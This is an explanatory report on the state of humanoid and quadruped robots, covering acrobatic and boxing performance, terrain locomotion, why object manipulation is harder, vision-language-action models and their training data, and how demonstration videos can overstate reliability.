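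| Breakdancing | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| Other acrobatics | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| All | 157 | 143 | 91% |

The large number of flips, the easiest category for this robot, raises the overall figure. If each category counted equally, the average would be 89%. Most failures happened on landing, when the sudden load was too much for the motors or battery. The same movements worked reliably in simulation, so the simulator still made them easier than they are in reality. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, co-wrote the paper, and the company has an interest in a good result, but the paper's account of the robot's failures makes the figures more credible.

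Ma and colleagues tested a different control policy on the same model of robot, the G1. The robot completed 18 of 20 attempts to reproduce recorded acrobatics, including a butterfly kick and an aerial cartwheel. When it copied the live movements of a person in a motion-capture suit, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at difficult movements, such as a standing flip, and in all 20 at easier ones, such as walking and crawling. These samples are too small to show whether this policy is better or worse than Wang and colleagues'.

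In Ma and colleagues' simulated comparison, the *OmniXtreme* control policy completed every movement in its own carefully prepared collection, but only 36% of a set of similar acrobatics from rougher recordings. Their own policy, which they designed for poor recordings, completed 91% of the second set. The comparison therefore favours their work, but the drop from 100% to 36% suggests that a robot's repertoire can depend heavily on how well engineers clean up the reference recordings.

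Gentler movements are more reliable. In *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026), a G1 completed 120 of 125 attempts at movements in various human styles. The five failures occurred when the researchers exaggerated the style, which made the upper body sway more and disrupted the timing of the steps.

An acrobatic success rate of about nine in ten is enough for a video, because the company can film again. A live show needs a higher rate. If twelve robots each had an independent 91% chance of completing a movement, all twelve would succeed only about a third of the time. Stage robots probably do better than this, because their makers can spend weeks preparing one routine for one floor.

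### Who chooses the next move

When a robot dances, its control policy keeps it upright but doesn't choose the next step. In *BeyondMimic*, a person had to restart the controller each time, even to repeat a movement. A person wearing a motion-capture suit chooses every movement the robot makes, and the same control policy can either copy the wearer live or perform a recorded routine.

A boxing robot has to choose its moves as well as keep its balance. People made those choices in the televised bouts of May 2025, but researchers have since automated them in the laboratory. *X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses two layers of software. The upper layer picks from 17 preset commands, including six punches, four steps and four dodges. The lower layer, a motion-tracking control policy, performs the chosen movement, which the robot has to finish before starting another.

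In 18 real bouts using AgiBot's A3 and Unitree's G1, no robot fell. The robots chose their own punches, but they located each other using external position trackers on their backs rather than by sight. Each robot sent its opponent the location of its body and fists. When the system lost track of a robot, that robot stopped attacking for safety. Partly as a result, the A3 was idle for about half of each round, and the G1 spent 22% of its time punching, compared with 45% in simulation. The robots also couldn't measure how hard a punch had landed.

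Liu and colleagues' system won 97.6% of 16,384 simulated bouts against an earlier system, *RoboStriker* (2026). Almost all those wins came because the opponent fell over, rather than on points. When Liu and colleagues gave both sides the same kind of balance controller and changed only how they learned strategy, their system won 64% of bouts. So most of its advantage over *RoboStriker* probably came from staying on its feet.

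In *RoboStriker*, the two-layer system won every bout against a version that tried to learn boxing by controlling all 29 joints directly. Learning when to punch can be quick once a robot can already move. In *HoloBoxing* (2026), researchers trained the upper layer for a G1 in seven minutes on one graphics card, using 14 recorded movements that totalled less than four minutes. The seven minutes exclude training the lower layer, which they took ready-made. Their planner did not use the score or the time remaining, so it could not change tactics to protect a lead.

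### Why these skills suit simulation

A humanoid's makers know its rigid parts and motors well, so they can use standard physics to predict fairly accurately how its body will move. On a hard, flat floor, a rough estimate of friction is enough for the simulation. The target motion is also specified exactly, so the computer can score the robot's pose against it at every instant without a person judging the attempt.

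Robots can struggle on surfaces that were missing from their training. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), researchers pushed and dragged a moving G1, and it kept or regained its balance. On a soft mattress, which it had not trained on, it could still squat and move its arms with both feet down, but the researchers concluded that it would need dedicated training to walk there stably. Cloth, cables and other soft objects cause similar trouble for robot hands (see the next section).

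### Quadrupeds on rough ground

Robot dogs balance more easily because they have four feet and a low body, but people expect them to work outdoors. Many now use a camera or lidar to adapt their steps to the terrain. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), Unitree's Go1 and Go2 used one forward-facing depth camera to cross a 70 cm gap, wider than any in their training, and a 21 cm obstacle at a metre per second. A control policy chose the gait, switching from a walk or trot to a bound or gallop as the robot approached an obstacle. These were video demonstrations, and their descriptions do not include a success rate.

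*LoComposition* (2026) reports success rates for a Go2, but from only five attempts per course. The robot succeeded every time on flat ground and on a 10 cm platform, and four times out of five on a course with 10 cm and 20 cm steps and a downhill ramp. Another version of the control policy had handled harder terrain in simulation but failed all five attempts at that course, so a policy that does better in simulation can do worse on a real robot.

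The training terrain also matters. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two control policies for a Go2 with wheels on its feet. With the policy trained for flat terrain, the robot climbed stairs with steps up to 7 cm high in at least 90% of attempts. The policy trained for rough terrain achieved the same rate with steps up to 23 cm high, which is taller than those of most household stairs.

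Forests are harder still. A South Korean quadruped, KAIST HOUND, completed a 340-metre trail with fallen trees, exposed roots and slippery leaves, according to *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026). A Go2 had much more trouble in woodland in Southampton, England, according to *ForEnt* (Kirdwichai and Tarapore, 2026). It got stuck or fell 69 times over about 1.7 km, an average of once every 25 metres. It tripped 33 times, mostly on fallen logs, and caught its legs in vegetation 21 times. Its body came to rest on a log or branch ten times, and its feet sank into soft soil five times.

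This is not a typical failure rate for robot dogs. Kirdwichai and Tarapore chose difficult ground because they wanted examples of failure. A person steered the robot with a joystick, and its walking control policy could not detect obstacles. The total also includes stops of more than three seconds, so the number of falls was lower. Results varied greatly from place to place, and one run of 227 metres had no failures.

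Adding cameras would help with logs, but less with wet ground. Kirdwichai and Tarapore tried four image-recognition methods on their recordings, training each on the first half of a run and testing it on the second. At one waterlogged site, all four classified the ground correctly less than 20% of the time, because the bog looked like solid earth.

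## Why is handling objects harder than a backflip?

A robot doing a backflip has to control only its own body, but a robot picking up an object also has to control the object, which may slip, bend or spill. When a robot dances, "the floor doesn't do anything", Brian Machado, head of the start-up Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 everyday tasks for robots, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Within four months, robots from Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes AI models for robots, had completed ten of them. They succeeded in only 52% of attempts, and on almost every task they took four to ten times as long as a person. To train a robot to turn a sock inside out, the company used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. The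 G1 humanoid in the previous section completed 96% of its flips and rolls, though engineers had prepared it for those particular movements too.

### What the hand has to cope with

To lift a cup between two fingers, a robot has to squeeze hard enough for friction to hold the cup up:

squeeze from each finger ≥ weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

The force needed to grip an object depends on friction, which a camera can't measure. A 300-gram cup of water weighs about 2.9 newtons. If two fingers hold it and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. Condensation that lowers the coefficient to 0.2 raises this to about 7.4 newtons, which might crush a paper cup.

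Small position errors also matter more on contact. A hand 5 mm out of place does no harm in mid-air, but against a hard surface the same error produces a force, because the arm's spring-like joints keep pushing. If the hand has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 newtons, about the weight of a bag of sugar. That is fine for wiping a table but could bend the pins of a connector. Jia Baoxiong, a researcher at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said the problem shrinks from the last ten centimetres to the last centimetre or even millimetre, according to SigmaLive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation.

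When a robot touches an object, its fingers often hide the object from the cameras, so the robot needs a sense of touch. 机器之心's *CoRL 2026重磅开源！Sharpa世界联觉模型实现真实扰动鲁棒手内操作* (2026) lists the difficulties of turning an object within the hand: noisy depth readings, sparse touch data, outside forces and unfamiliar objects. Many existing methods avoid these problems by using a fixed object, a set starting position or ideal sensors.

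Touch data is also hard to share between robot hands because their sensors work in different ways. Some detect the movement of a magnet in soft skin, some film a soft pad from inside, and others measure how pressure changes a material's electrical resistance. A model trained on one kind of sensor can't simply be used with another. To develop a sense of touch that different hands can share, Robbyant, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Ant Group, trained a model called LingBot-Touch on nearly 5,000 hours of readings from all three kinds, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026).

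Soft materials are harder to handle than rigid ones. Six numbers give the position and angle of a rigid box, but a shirt can crumple in countless ways, so a robot has no fixed shape to track. Simulators used to model this badly, which is one of the main reasons simulation has helped robots with dancing more than with housework. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes a new version of Nvidia's training software that can model cables, cloth and a strawberry deforming in a robot's grip. This reduces the problem, but a simulated shirt still has to behave enough like a real one for the skill to transfer.

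Most useful jobs also take many steps. If a robot completes each step 95% of the time and can't recover from a failure, it completes ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time. The robot also has to remember what it has done. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's latest model could store up to 15 minutes of memory by condensing what it had seen into text. Holson's second list, from January 2026, includes two tasks he called "long horizon", taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, though each takes a person five minutes at most.

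### Inside a vision-language-action model

A computer can score a robot's dance against a reference movement, but folding a shirt has no single correct hand path, and it is hard to write a formula for a neat fold. Most developers therefore start with human demonstrations, which they use to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

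Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe Physical Intelligence's version, which works in a repeating cycle:

1. The model receives recent images from several cameras, the angles of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". It can also receive the next smaller step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. A "backbone" with about four billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, interprets the images and words. It began as Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google, so it could recognise a fridge before it had any robot training.
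3. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses the backbone's internal results to produce a short sequence of movements called an action chunk.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and starts again.

The action expert has to learn from demonstrators who do the same job in different ways. If half of them reached 10 cm to the left of a vase and half reached 10 cm to the right, a network that learned the average would drive the arm into the vase.

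A method called flow matching avoids this. The network starts with random numbers and corrects them in small steps until they form one plausible movement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a Xiaomi model that uses five steps. In training, the computer mixes a recorded action with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the action. If the recorded action is a movement of 10 mm and the random value is −5 mm, the difference is 15 mm. Each of the five steps adds 3 mm, so the value goes from −5 to −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10 mm.

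Learning from demonstrations in this way is called imitation learning. Its basic loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −average of log π(a | o, ℓ)

Here *o* is what the robot senses, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* is the action chunk the demonstrator produced, and π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability the model gives that chunk. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and rises to 2.3 when it is 0.1. Flow matching can't calculate the probability exactly, so engineers instead minimise the squared error in the predicted direction, which has roughly the same effect.

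During training, the model gets a good score for copying people's actions in the situations those people were in. The score doesn't depend on whether the cup reached the shelf.

### Why small errors grow

A robot's own errors can put it in situations that its training demonstrations didn't cover. If the gripper arrives a centimetre too far to the left, it may nudge the cup to a position that never appeared in the demonstrations. The model's next action is then less reliable, so the cup may move further.

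A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a task needs *T* decisions and the model has a small chance *ε* of getting each one wrong in a familiar situation. If the robot recovers immediately from every error, it makes *εT* wrong decisions on average. If it never recovers, an error at the first decision spoils all *T*, an error at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The average is then at most

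ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

A robot that makes one error per thousand decisions will, in a task of 100 decisions, make 0.1 wrong decisions on average if it always recovers and up to about 5 if it never does. In a task of 200 decisions, these figures rise to 0.2 and about 20. Real robots fall in between, because some errors are harmless and some of the demonstrations they learn from happen to include a recovery.

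The control policy behind a backflip has much less of this problem, because it has already practised recovering from its own errors in simulation.

Action chunks help a little because the model makes fewer decisions, but the robot can't react to new images in the middle of a chunk. Human corrections address the cause more directly. The Chinese delivery company Meituan has a method called Rollback for its model, Meituan-Robotics-0. Rollback pairs the movements a person interrupted with the person's correction, so the model gets an example of what to avoid and one of what to do, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026).

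Ai and colleagues also train their model on failed attempts. They label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, because without such labels the model would imitate failures as readily as successes. When the robot is working, its operators can then ask for fast, top-quality movement without mistakes.

A robot can also face an unfamiliar situation without making an error. According to SigmaLive, a robot that has learned a task at one workstation may fail when the lighting, camera angle, surface or equipment changes.

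### World models

*Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* describes a world model as one that predicts what will happen next, such as how an object will shift when a robot squeezes it. MERICS calls the idea broad and ill-defined, and developers do use the term for several different things.

In π0.7, a separate world model generates a picture of what the cameras should see at the end of the next step, and the action expert aims for that scene. The picture can show the gripper around a fridge handle, whereas the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold it. The world model began as a 14-billion-parameter image generator that had already learned from web images what kitchens and fridges look like.

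Other systems combine the two jobs. Nvidia's GR00T 2, which Docca calls a "world action model", predicts how the robot's actions will change its surroundings while choosing those actions. Chinese companies developing world models include SenseTime, Huawei and XPeng.

They are attractive mainly because they can learn from ordinary video, which shows what happens to objects but contains no robot commands. But video of a hand around a cup doesn't show how hard the hand is squeezing, which limits their usefulness for handling objects.

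### The main models

Chinese developers started with models for particular jobs, such as Galbot's GraspVLA, TrackVLA and GroceryVLA. AgiBot's first general model, GO-1, appeared in 2025 and used a vision-language model, but MERICS does not count it as a full vision-language-action model.

AgiBot's GO-3 Preview, from October 2026, is much more ambitious. One network interprets the scene, predicts what will happen and generates the robot's actions. AgiBot tested it on 100 tasks without first giving it demonstrations of them. Chinese government media reported that the average success rate rose from 13.4% to 56.4% with more training data and, in a separate experiment, from 56.2% to 73.2% with larger models.

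Xiaomi's researchers tested Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on putting away shoes, packing bags, and tidying tables and sofas, in rooms and with objects that were not in its training data. The five-billion-parameter version succeeded in 75% of attempts and the ten-billion-parameter version in 79%. The training data did include the four tasks, so the result shows that the model can do familiar tasks with new rooms and objects, which is easier than doing new tasks. For four unfamiliar tasks, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer, the model needed an average of nine hours of demonstrations per task. It then succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, after the same extra training.

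Google DeepMind built the first model of this type, RT-2. Its Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July 2026, is a single model that can control a humanoid's whole body (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). Its dexterity still lagged, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026). An update in November was meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The American company Figure runs its humanoids on its own model, Helix.

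Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 can fold laundry with a type of robot for which it had no laundry examples. The model also put a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance new to it, while a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues see these results as a sign that the model can combine old skills in new ways, which earlier models mostly could not do. Even so, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which outside developers upload their own data and adapt a model to each application.

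GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations of them. With one demonstration per task its average success rate was 71%, and with five it was 95%. "At least once" is a much easier standard than AgiBot's average, so the two companies' results without demonstrations are not comparable. (A later section covers independent tests.)

Much of this progress comes from arms on a fixed base. *HuGe* (2026) reports that such arms have folded clothes, inserted connectors and made coffee autonomously. A legged humanoid has to balance while doing these tasks, and each reach or push shifts its body, which also moves its hands.

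### Where the training data comes from

A language model can learn from text that people have already written. But until recently almost nobody recorded robot movements on a large scale, so robot companies have to produce most of their training data themselves.

#### Teleoperation

A computer can record the camera images and commands while a person teleoperates a robot. The recording fits the robot exactly, but one person can usually produce only an hour of data per hour of work, or much less. UBTech runs more than 100 humanoids at a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, and about a dozen trainers were guiding some of them when Reuters visited. The robots sort crates, package noodles and make coffee. According to SigmaLive, a novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer 50. If each attempt took 30 seconds, one usable movement would take the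 novice two and a half hours and the experienced trainer 25 minutes.

A larger centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district has about 200 trainers and 100 of Leju's Kuavo humanoids. Its 10,000 square metres contain full-size copies of 16 settings, including factories and homes, according to Beijing Shijingshan's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). Trainers change the lighting or put obstacles in front of a cup so the robots encounter more than one version of a task. Hou (2026) reported in *DO ANDROIDS DREAM OF DOMESTIC FEATS?* that new staff can work alone after a day or two but take about a month to become fully proficient.

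The Beijing centre can produce more than eight million records a year. If each of its 100 robots works 2,000 hours in that time, each produces 40 records an hour, or one every 90 seconds. At 30 seconds per attempt, an expert in Liuzhou would produce two or three usable movements an hour. The Beijing centre probably counts much more than usable movements as records. Its technical director told Hou that the centre values failures, such as a dropped cup, and that some records last only seconds. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of how much a robot can learn from them.

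Teleoperated data also tends to repeat a few tasks in a few places. In February 2026, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) used 338 hours of it for taking apart Lego and 400 hours for folding towels. Xiaomi's next model needed nine hours for each new task, which is a large improvement even though the tasks were different.

#### Handheld grippers and human video

Xiaomi's researchers made that improvement largely with data collected without a robot. People carried handheld grippers with cameras through homes, shops, offices and factories, and recorded more than 100,000 hours of work. Another AI model labelled all of it in about two weeks. The researchers then added about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data so that the model could learn to control real arms.

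Human video costs even less to collect, because a person can wear a camera while doing an ordinary job. But video doesn't record force, and a human hand moves differently from a gripper. Software has to estimate the hand's position in three dimensions and translate it into movements the robot can make. *HuGe* trains humanoids mainly on first-person human demonstrations and uses robot recordings to adapt the model to the robot's body.

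#### Simulation and homes

Galbot relies heavily on simulation, including DexGraspNet, a collection of simulated hand grasps. Simulation can generate grasps continuously and record the exact contact force of each. Unlike demonstrations, it also lets a robot make its own mistakes. But the robot may learn to grip simulated objects that behave only roughly like real ones.

Another Chinese company, X Square Robot, said in April 2026 that it had trained its models on data from 100 households. Homes have bad lighting, clutter and objects that designers of a training centre wouldn't think to include. But 100 is a small sample of the world's homes, and the number of different tasks matters as much as the number of homes.

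#### Does the industry need 100 million hours?

The analyst Poe Zhao writes in SigmaLive that the industry has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data and needs 100 million. Zhao attributes the figures to "industry estimates" but doesn't name a source, explain the method or define "high-quality". Published totals vary a lot depending on the definition used.

| Developer | Type of data | Hours |
|---|---|---|
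| Dyna Robotics | First-person human video | More than 1,000,000 |
| Nvidia | First-person human video | 100,000 |
| Xiaomi | Handheld grippers | More than 100,000 |
| Meituan | Robot movements | 15,060 |
| Xiaomi | Mostly robot movements | About 10,000 |
| Robbyant | Touch readings | Nearly 5,000 |

The estimated world total of 500,000 hours can't include all human video, because Dyna Robotics (2026), an American company, has twice that much by itself. If the estimate covers only teleoperation, the target is out of reach through teleoperation, since a centre with 100 robots each recording for 2,000 hours a year would need about 500 years to meet it.

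The only way to test the 100 million figure is to measure how the success rate changes with the amount of data, which Xiaomi's researchers did on a smaller scale. Without recordings from handheld grippers, their model succeeded in 26% of attempts in unfamiliar rooms. The rate rose to 53% with about 2,500 hours of recordings, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours.

The last doubling cut failures from 31% to 25%, or by about a fifth. If every further doubling also cut them by a fifth, 100 million hours would bring failures down to about 2%. If each cut them by only a tenth, failures would fall to about 7%. This extrapolates a long way from one small experiment on four tasks, so it can't confirm the estimate, but it suggests that 100 million hours isn't an absurd guess if developers change only the amount of data. They are also changing much else, including the size of the models and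 the variety of the recordings, and either could reduce the hours needed.

### "Self-evolving" robots

Unitree is trying to reduce the human work involved. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, its founder, Wang Xingxing, described a "self-evolving physical AI" system. An AI model searches research papers, writes control code, tests it in simulation and then runs it on a real robot. AI systems and human engineers assess the result, and their assessment is used in the next round, according to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026). Unitree was still developing the system, and the benefits Wang described were potential ones.

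The loop should work best for tasks like running and dancing, where a simulator is accurate and a computer can score the result. Unitree is already strong at these. For handling objects, someone first has to build a good simulation of each task. AI may be able to do some of that too. According to Docca, a company called MicroAGI automates building and calibrating simulations to teach a robot arm to swap network cables.

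AgiBot's Genie Master software is designed to let a robot improve itself on the job. It runs on a G2 robot in a Shanghai convenience store, where the robot packs hot food, fetches goods and restocks shelves. According to IT之家's *智元发布具身Agent框架Genie Master* (2026), the software looks for the cause of each failure and adjusts the robot's approach without human demonstrations or debugging. The article repeats AgiBot's claim that this is an industry first.

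AgiBot said the robot completed 28.6% of its tasks on the first day and a steady 85.7% after the fifth. Those percentages match two out of seven and six out of seven, so the number of attempts may have been very small. A robot that improves within a week in one store is still useful, even if the improvement doesn't carry over to the next.

### Is a "ChatGPT moment" one or two years away?

At the August conference, Wang Xingxing said that embodied AI's "ChatGPT moment", when robots can handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks, could come in two to ten years. By mid-October he had shortened this to a year or two. He cited OpenAI's GPT-6, which had improved understanding across the industry, and said that GPT-7 might completely solve the current bottlenecks, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

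Research partly supports him. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) found that general vision-language models can do some manipulation tasks without training on robot actions, once researchers explain how commands correspond to positions in space. If so, better general models could improve robots without millions of hours of new recordings. Learning from few examples has also advanced quickly. In August, researchers taught a robot running the Gen1.5 model to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot turned the banana sideways and swept with it, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026).

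A general model is most likely to help a robot decide what to do, but it is less clear whether it will help the robot judge how hard to squeeze an object. *Show-Harness* (2026) describes the trade-off: a model adapted to motor signals loses much of its broad knowledge and usually needs new robot data for each family of tasks, while a model that only gives high-level directions gets no information about how the robot carries them out.

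Other specialists expect a longer wait. Chang Ning, who works on robot simulation in Shanghai, told Hou that a robot housekeeper might be 10 to 20 years away. Rodney Brooks, who helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that general-purpose humanoids will not be in homes soon and are not safe enough to be near people, according to Deccan Herald. Understanding AI expects solving the remaining problems to take many years and perhaps decades. It compares robotics with self-driving cars, which gave impressive demonstrations in 2015 but still operate in a limited number of cities.

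The disagreement is partly about what robots must achieve. Chang and Brooks mean a machine that people could trust in their homes. Wang's definition requires only that robots can handle many unfamiliar tasks, and he didn't say how often they must succeed. GR00T 2, which completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations, already meets a weak version of that definition, and a robot that meets it more convincingly by 2028 is quite likely. A dependable housekeeper by then is unlikely, because it would have to get nearly every step right for hours with nobody there to reset it. Wang said in October that robots still had to become more efficient and more general before large-scale use, which he expected to take "the next few years".

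## What can a demonstration establish about reliability?

A genuine demonstration proves that a robot can do something at least once, under that day's conditions. The motors must be strong enough, the joints must survive the load, and the control policy must work at least some of the time. But the demonstration doesn't show how often the robot succeeds, how it would perform elsewhere, or whether a person was controlling it.

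People tend to infer more than a demonstration shows when the robot looks human. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the American company Agility Robotics, says viewers assume a dancing humanoid can do everything else a human dancer can. They are less likely to assume this about a robot arm making the same moves.

### How many clean runs are enough?

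Suppose a robot has the same probability *p* of failing on every attempt, and no attempt affects the next. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible failure rate, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" to limit the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. (For fewer than about 30 runs the approximation is rough, so the table uses the exact formula.)

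| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that fails 19 times out of 20 can still give one perfect performance. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one fails.

Researchers often use slightly wider intervals, which allow for error in both directions. Ten successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, by the method in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes out of 20.

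Small tests are least precise when a robot fails about half the time. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a measured success rate near 50% could be wrong by about 30 percentage points either way after ten attempts, and by about ten points after 100. A G1 succeeded in 91% of the 157 acrobatic attempts described earlier, which suggests a true success rate between roughly 86% and 95%. To tell apart two robots with success rates of 60% and 70%, *Physical AI* recommends about 356 independent attempts with each.

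The same rule applies to hours for a robot that works continuously. Its mean time between failures is the average operating time between faults that stop it. If the robot runs for *T* hours without a fault, that mean is probably at least *T*/3. An eight-hour shift without a fault therefore shows only that the mean is probably at least 2 hours and 40 minutes. To show that it is probably at least 1,000 hours, testers would need about 3,000 hours without a fault, which ten robots could complete in 300 hours each if their faults were independent.

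How reliable a robot must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. A shop may tolerate a robot that drops one packet of noodles in a hundred, but a hospital couldn't accept that rate for lifting patients. Self-driving cars are an extreme case. Showing by road testing alone that their fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers would take about five billion miles, which *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes as prohibitive.

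Testers can learn more from each attempt by scoring how far the robot got. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which it took 80 pass-or-fail attempts to establish a difference between robots, but only 18 attempts with graded scores. It also warns that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. For example, if a robot picks up one new mug 100 times, testers have evidence about only one unfamiliar object.

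According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests can also support a reliability claim only for the software version that testers used. A company that changes its control policy every month has to restart its count of tests each time, though earlier results may still give it some reason for confidence.

### How choosing the best take hides failures

If a robot succeeds once in ten attempts, the probability that 50 takes include at least one good one is

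1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995

If a company films 50 attempts and releases the best one, a robot that succeeds one time in ten will almost certainly produce a good take, and so will a robot that succeeds nine times in ten. Viewers can learn almost nothing from the clip about which of the two they are watching. A single live attempt, announced beforehand, would be far more informative, because the better robot would be nine times as likely to succeed. The clip is still evidence against very low reliability, since a robot that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would have only about a 5% chance of producing a good take in 50.

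Companies have more reason to choose which take to show when a task is long. If a job has 20 steps and the robot completes each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole job 82% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 36%, but the robot still has an 89% chance of at least one perfect run in five takes.

A clip can also make a robot look more reliable than it is by ending before the task does. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues tested robot arms that had to flip a pancake and then put it on a plate. With one control policy, the arms flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts but completed the task in only four, so videos that stopped after the flip would have shown no failures.

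A demonstration video can leave out many failures. For Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a researcher spent a year inside a robotics laboratory, where a humanoid failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. It eventually succeeded, slowly and with a jittering arm, and that success took up one second of the engineers' demonstration video.

### Why many robots together are not many tests

Robots that perform together usually run copies of the same control policy, follow the same routine and stand on the same floor, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A show in which 16 robots dance without a fall is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than 16 independent runs without a fall, which would put the failure rate below about 17% with 95% confidence.

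A standard correction for this is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

A correlation of 0 means the robots' results are independent, and 1 means they always match. With a correlation of 0.5, 16 robots provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Correlation also makes a perfect group performance less surprising. The twelve robots in the earlier example, each with a 91% chance of success, would all succeed about a third of the time if their failures were independent, but 91% of the time if they always succeeded or failed together.

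Repeated runs of one robot may not be independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that software failures can cluster because difficult conditions last for a while or because a first error leaves the system in a bad state. In a robot, a hard landing might loosen a joint and make another fall more likely. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence can make reliability claims too optimistic. In some cases, a series of tests without failures justifies less confidence than a series with a few, presumably because the absence of failures can also mean that conditions stayed easy.

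### What the camera leaves out

Frequent cuts in a video can hide that a robot never completed the whole task. In NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti comments on a video of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. The only uncut shot longer than a few seconds showed the robot walking slowly on flat ground. The rest of the video changed viewpoint every two or three seconds, which Righetti said usually suggests that a robot isn't performing the task well.

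Playback speed is easier to check because companies sometimes print it on the screen. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that robots are usually very slow, partly for safety. At four times normal speed, a one-minute video of a robot clearing a table shows four minutes of work.

A viewer also can't tell how carefully someone arranged the scene. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two control policies for folding a shirt from five starting positions. The policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time overall, but both succeeded every time from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A company could film many successful folds in a row by always laying the shirt in one of those three positions.

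Even small changes to a room can affect how well a policy works. One of these policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of the positions. After staff reorganised the laboratory, the researchers tested the policy again from the same positions, and it failed all eight times.

Preparation is fair, but it limits what a result means. Before the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, teams put lidar on their robots' heads and made a three-dimensional map of the skating oval, which let the robots locate themselves to within centimetres, according to Xie's *扔掉遥控器，是具身智能的终极关卡* (2026). The robots ran autonomously, but they had a map of the track, which made the task easier than running down an unfamiliar street.

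A video may leave out the staff helping a robot. At an obstacle race described by Just Tech, four engineers worked around one humanoid. Two held a frame to catch it if it fell, and two steered it with a keyboard and a remote control, but the camera operator filmed only the robot. A video also would not have shown the laboratory's repairs, which often took between several days and two weeks. A buyer would care a lot if a machine needed a week of repairs after a day of work.

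### Who was in control?

Hidden operators are much older than modern robots. A chess-playing machine of the 1770s concealed a human player. In the late 1970s, the American company Quasar Industries claimed that its household robot, Klatu, could mop floors, wash dishes and hold conversations. Four people from Carnegie Mellon University's AI laboratory went to see it in a Pittsburgh department store because reporters kept asking why its speech recognition was better than the lab's. They found a man in a blue suit about ten feet from the robot, muttering into his hand whenever it spoke, according to 斯马克开源 (2026), in *2027——人形机器人“电影宣发”大撞车之年*.

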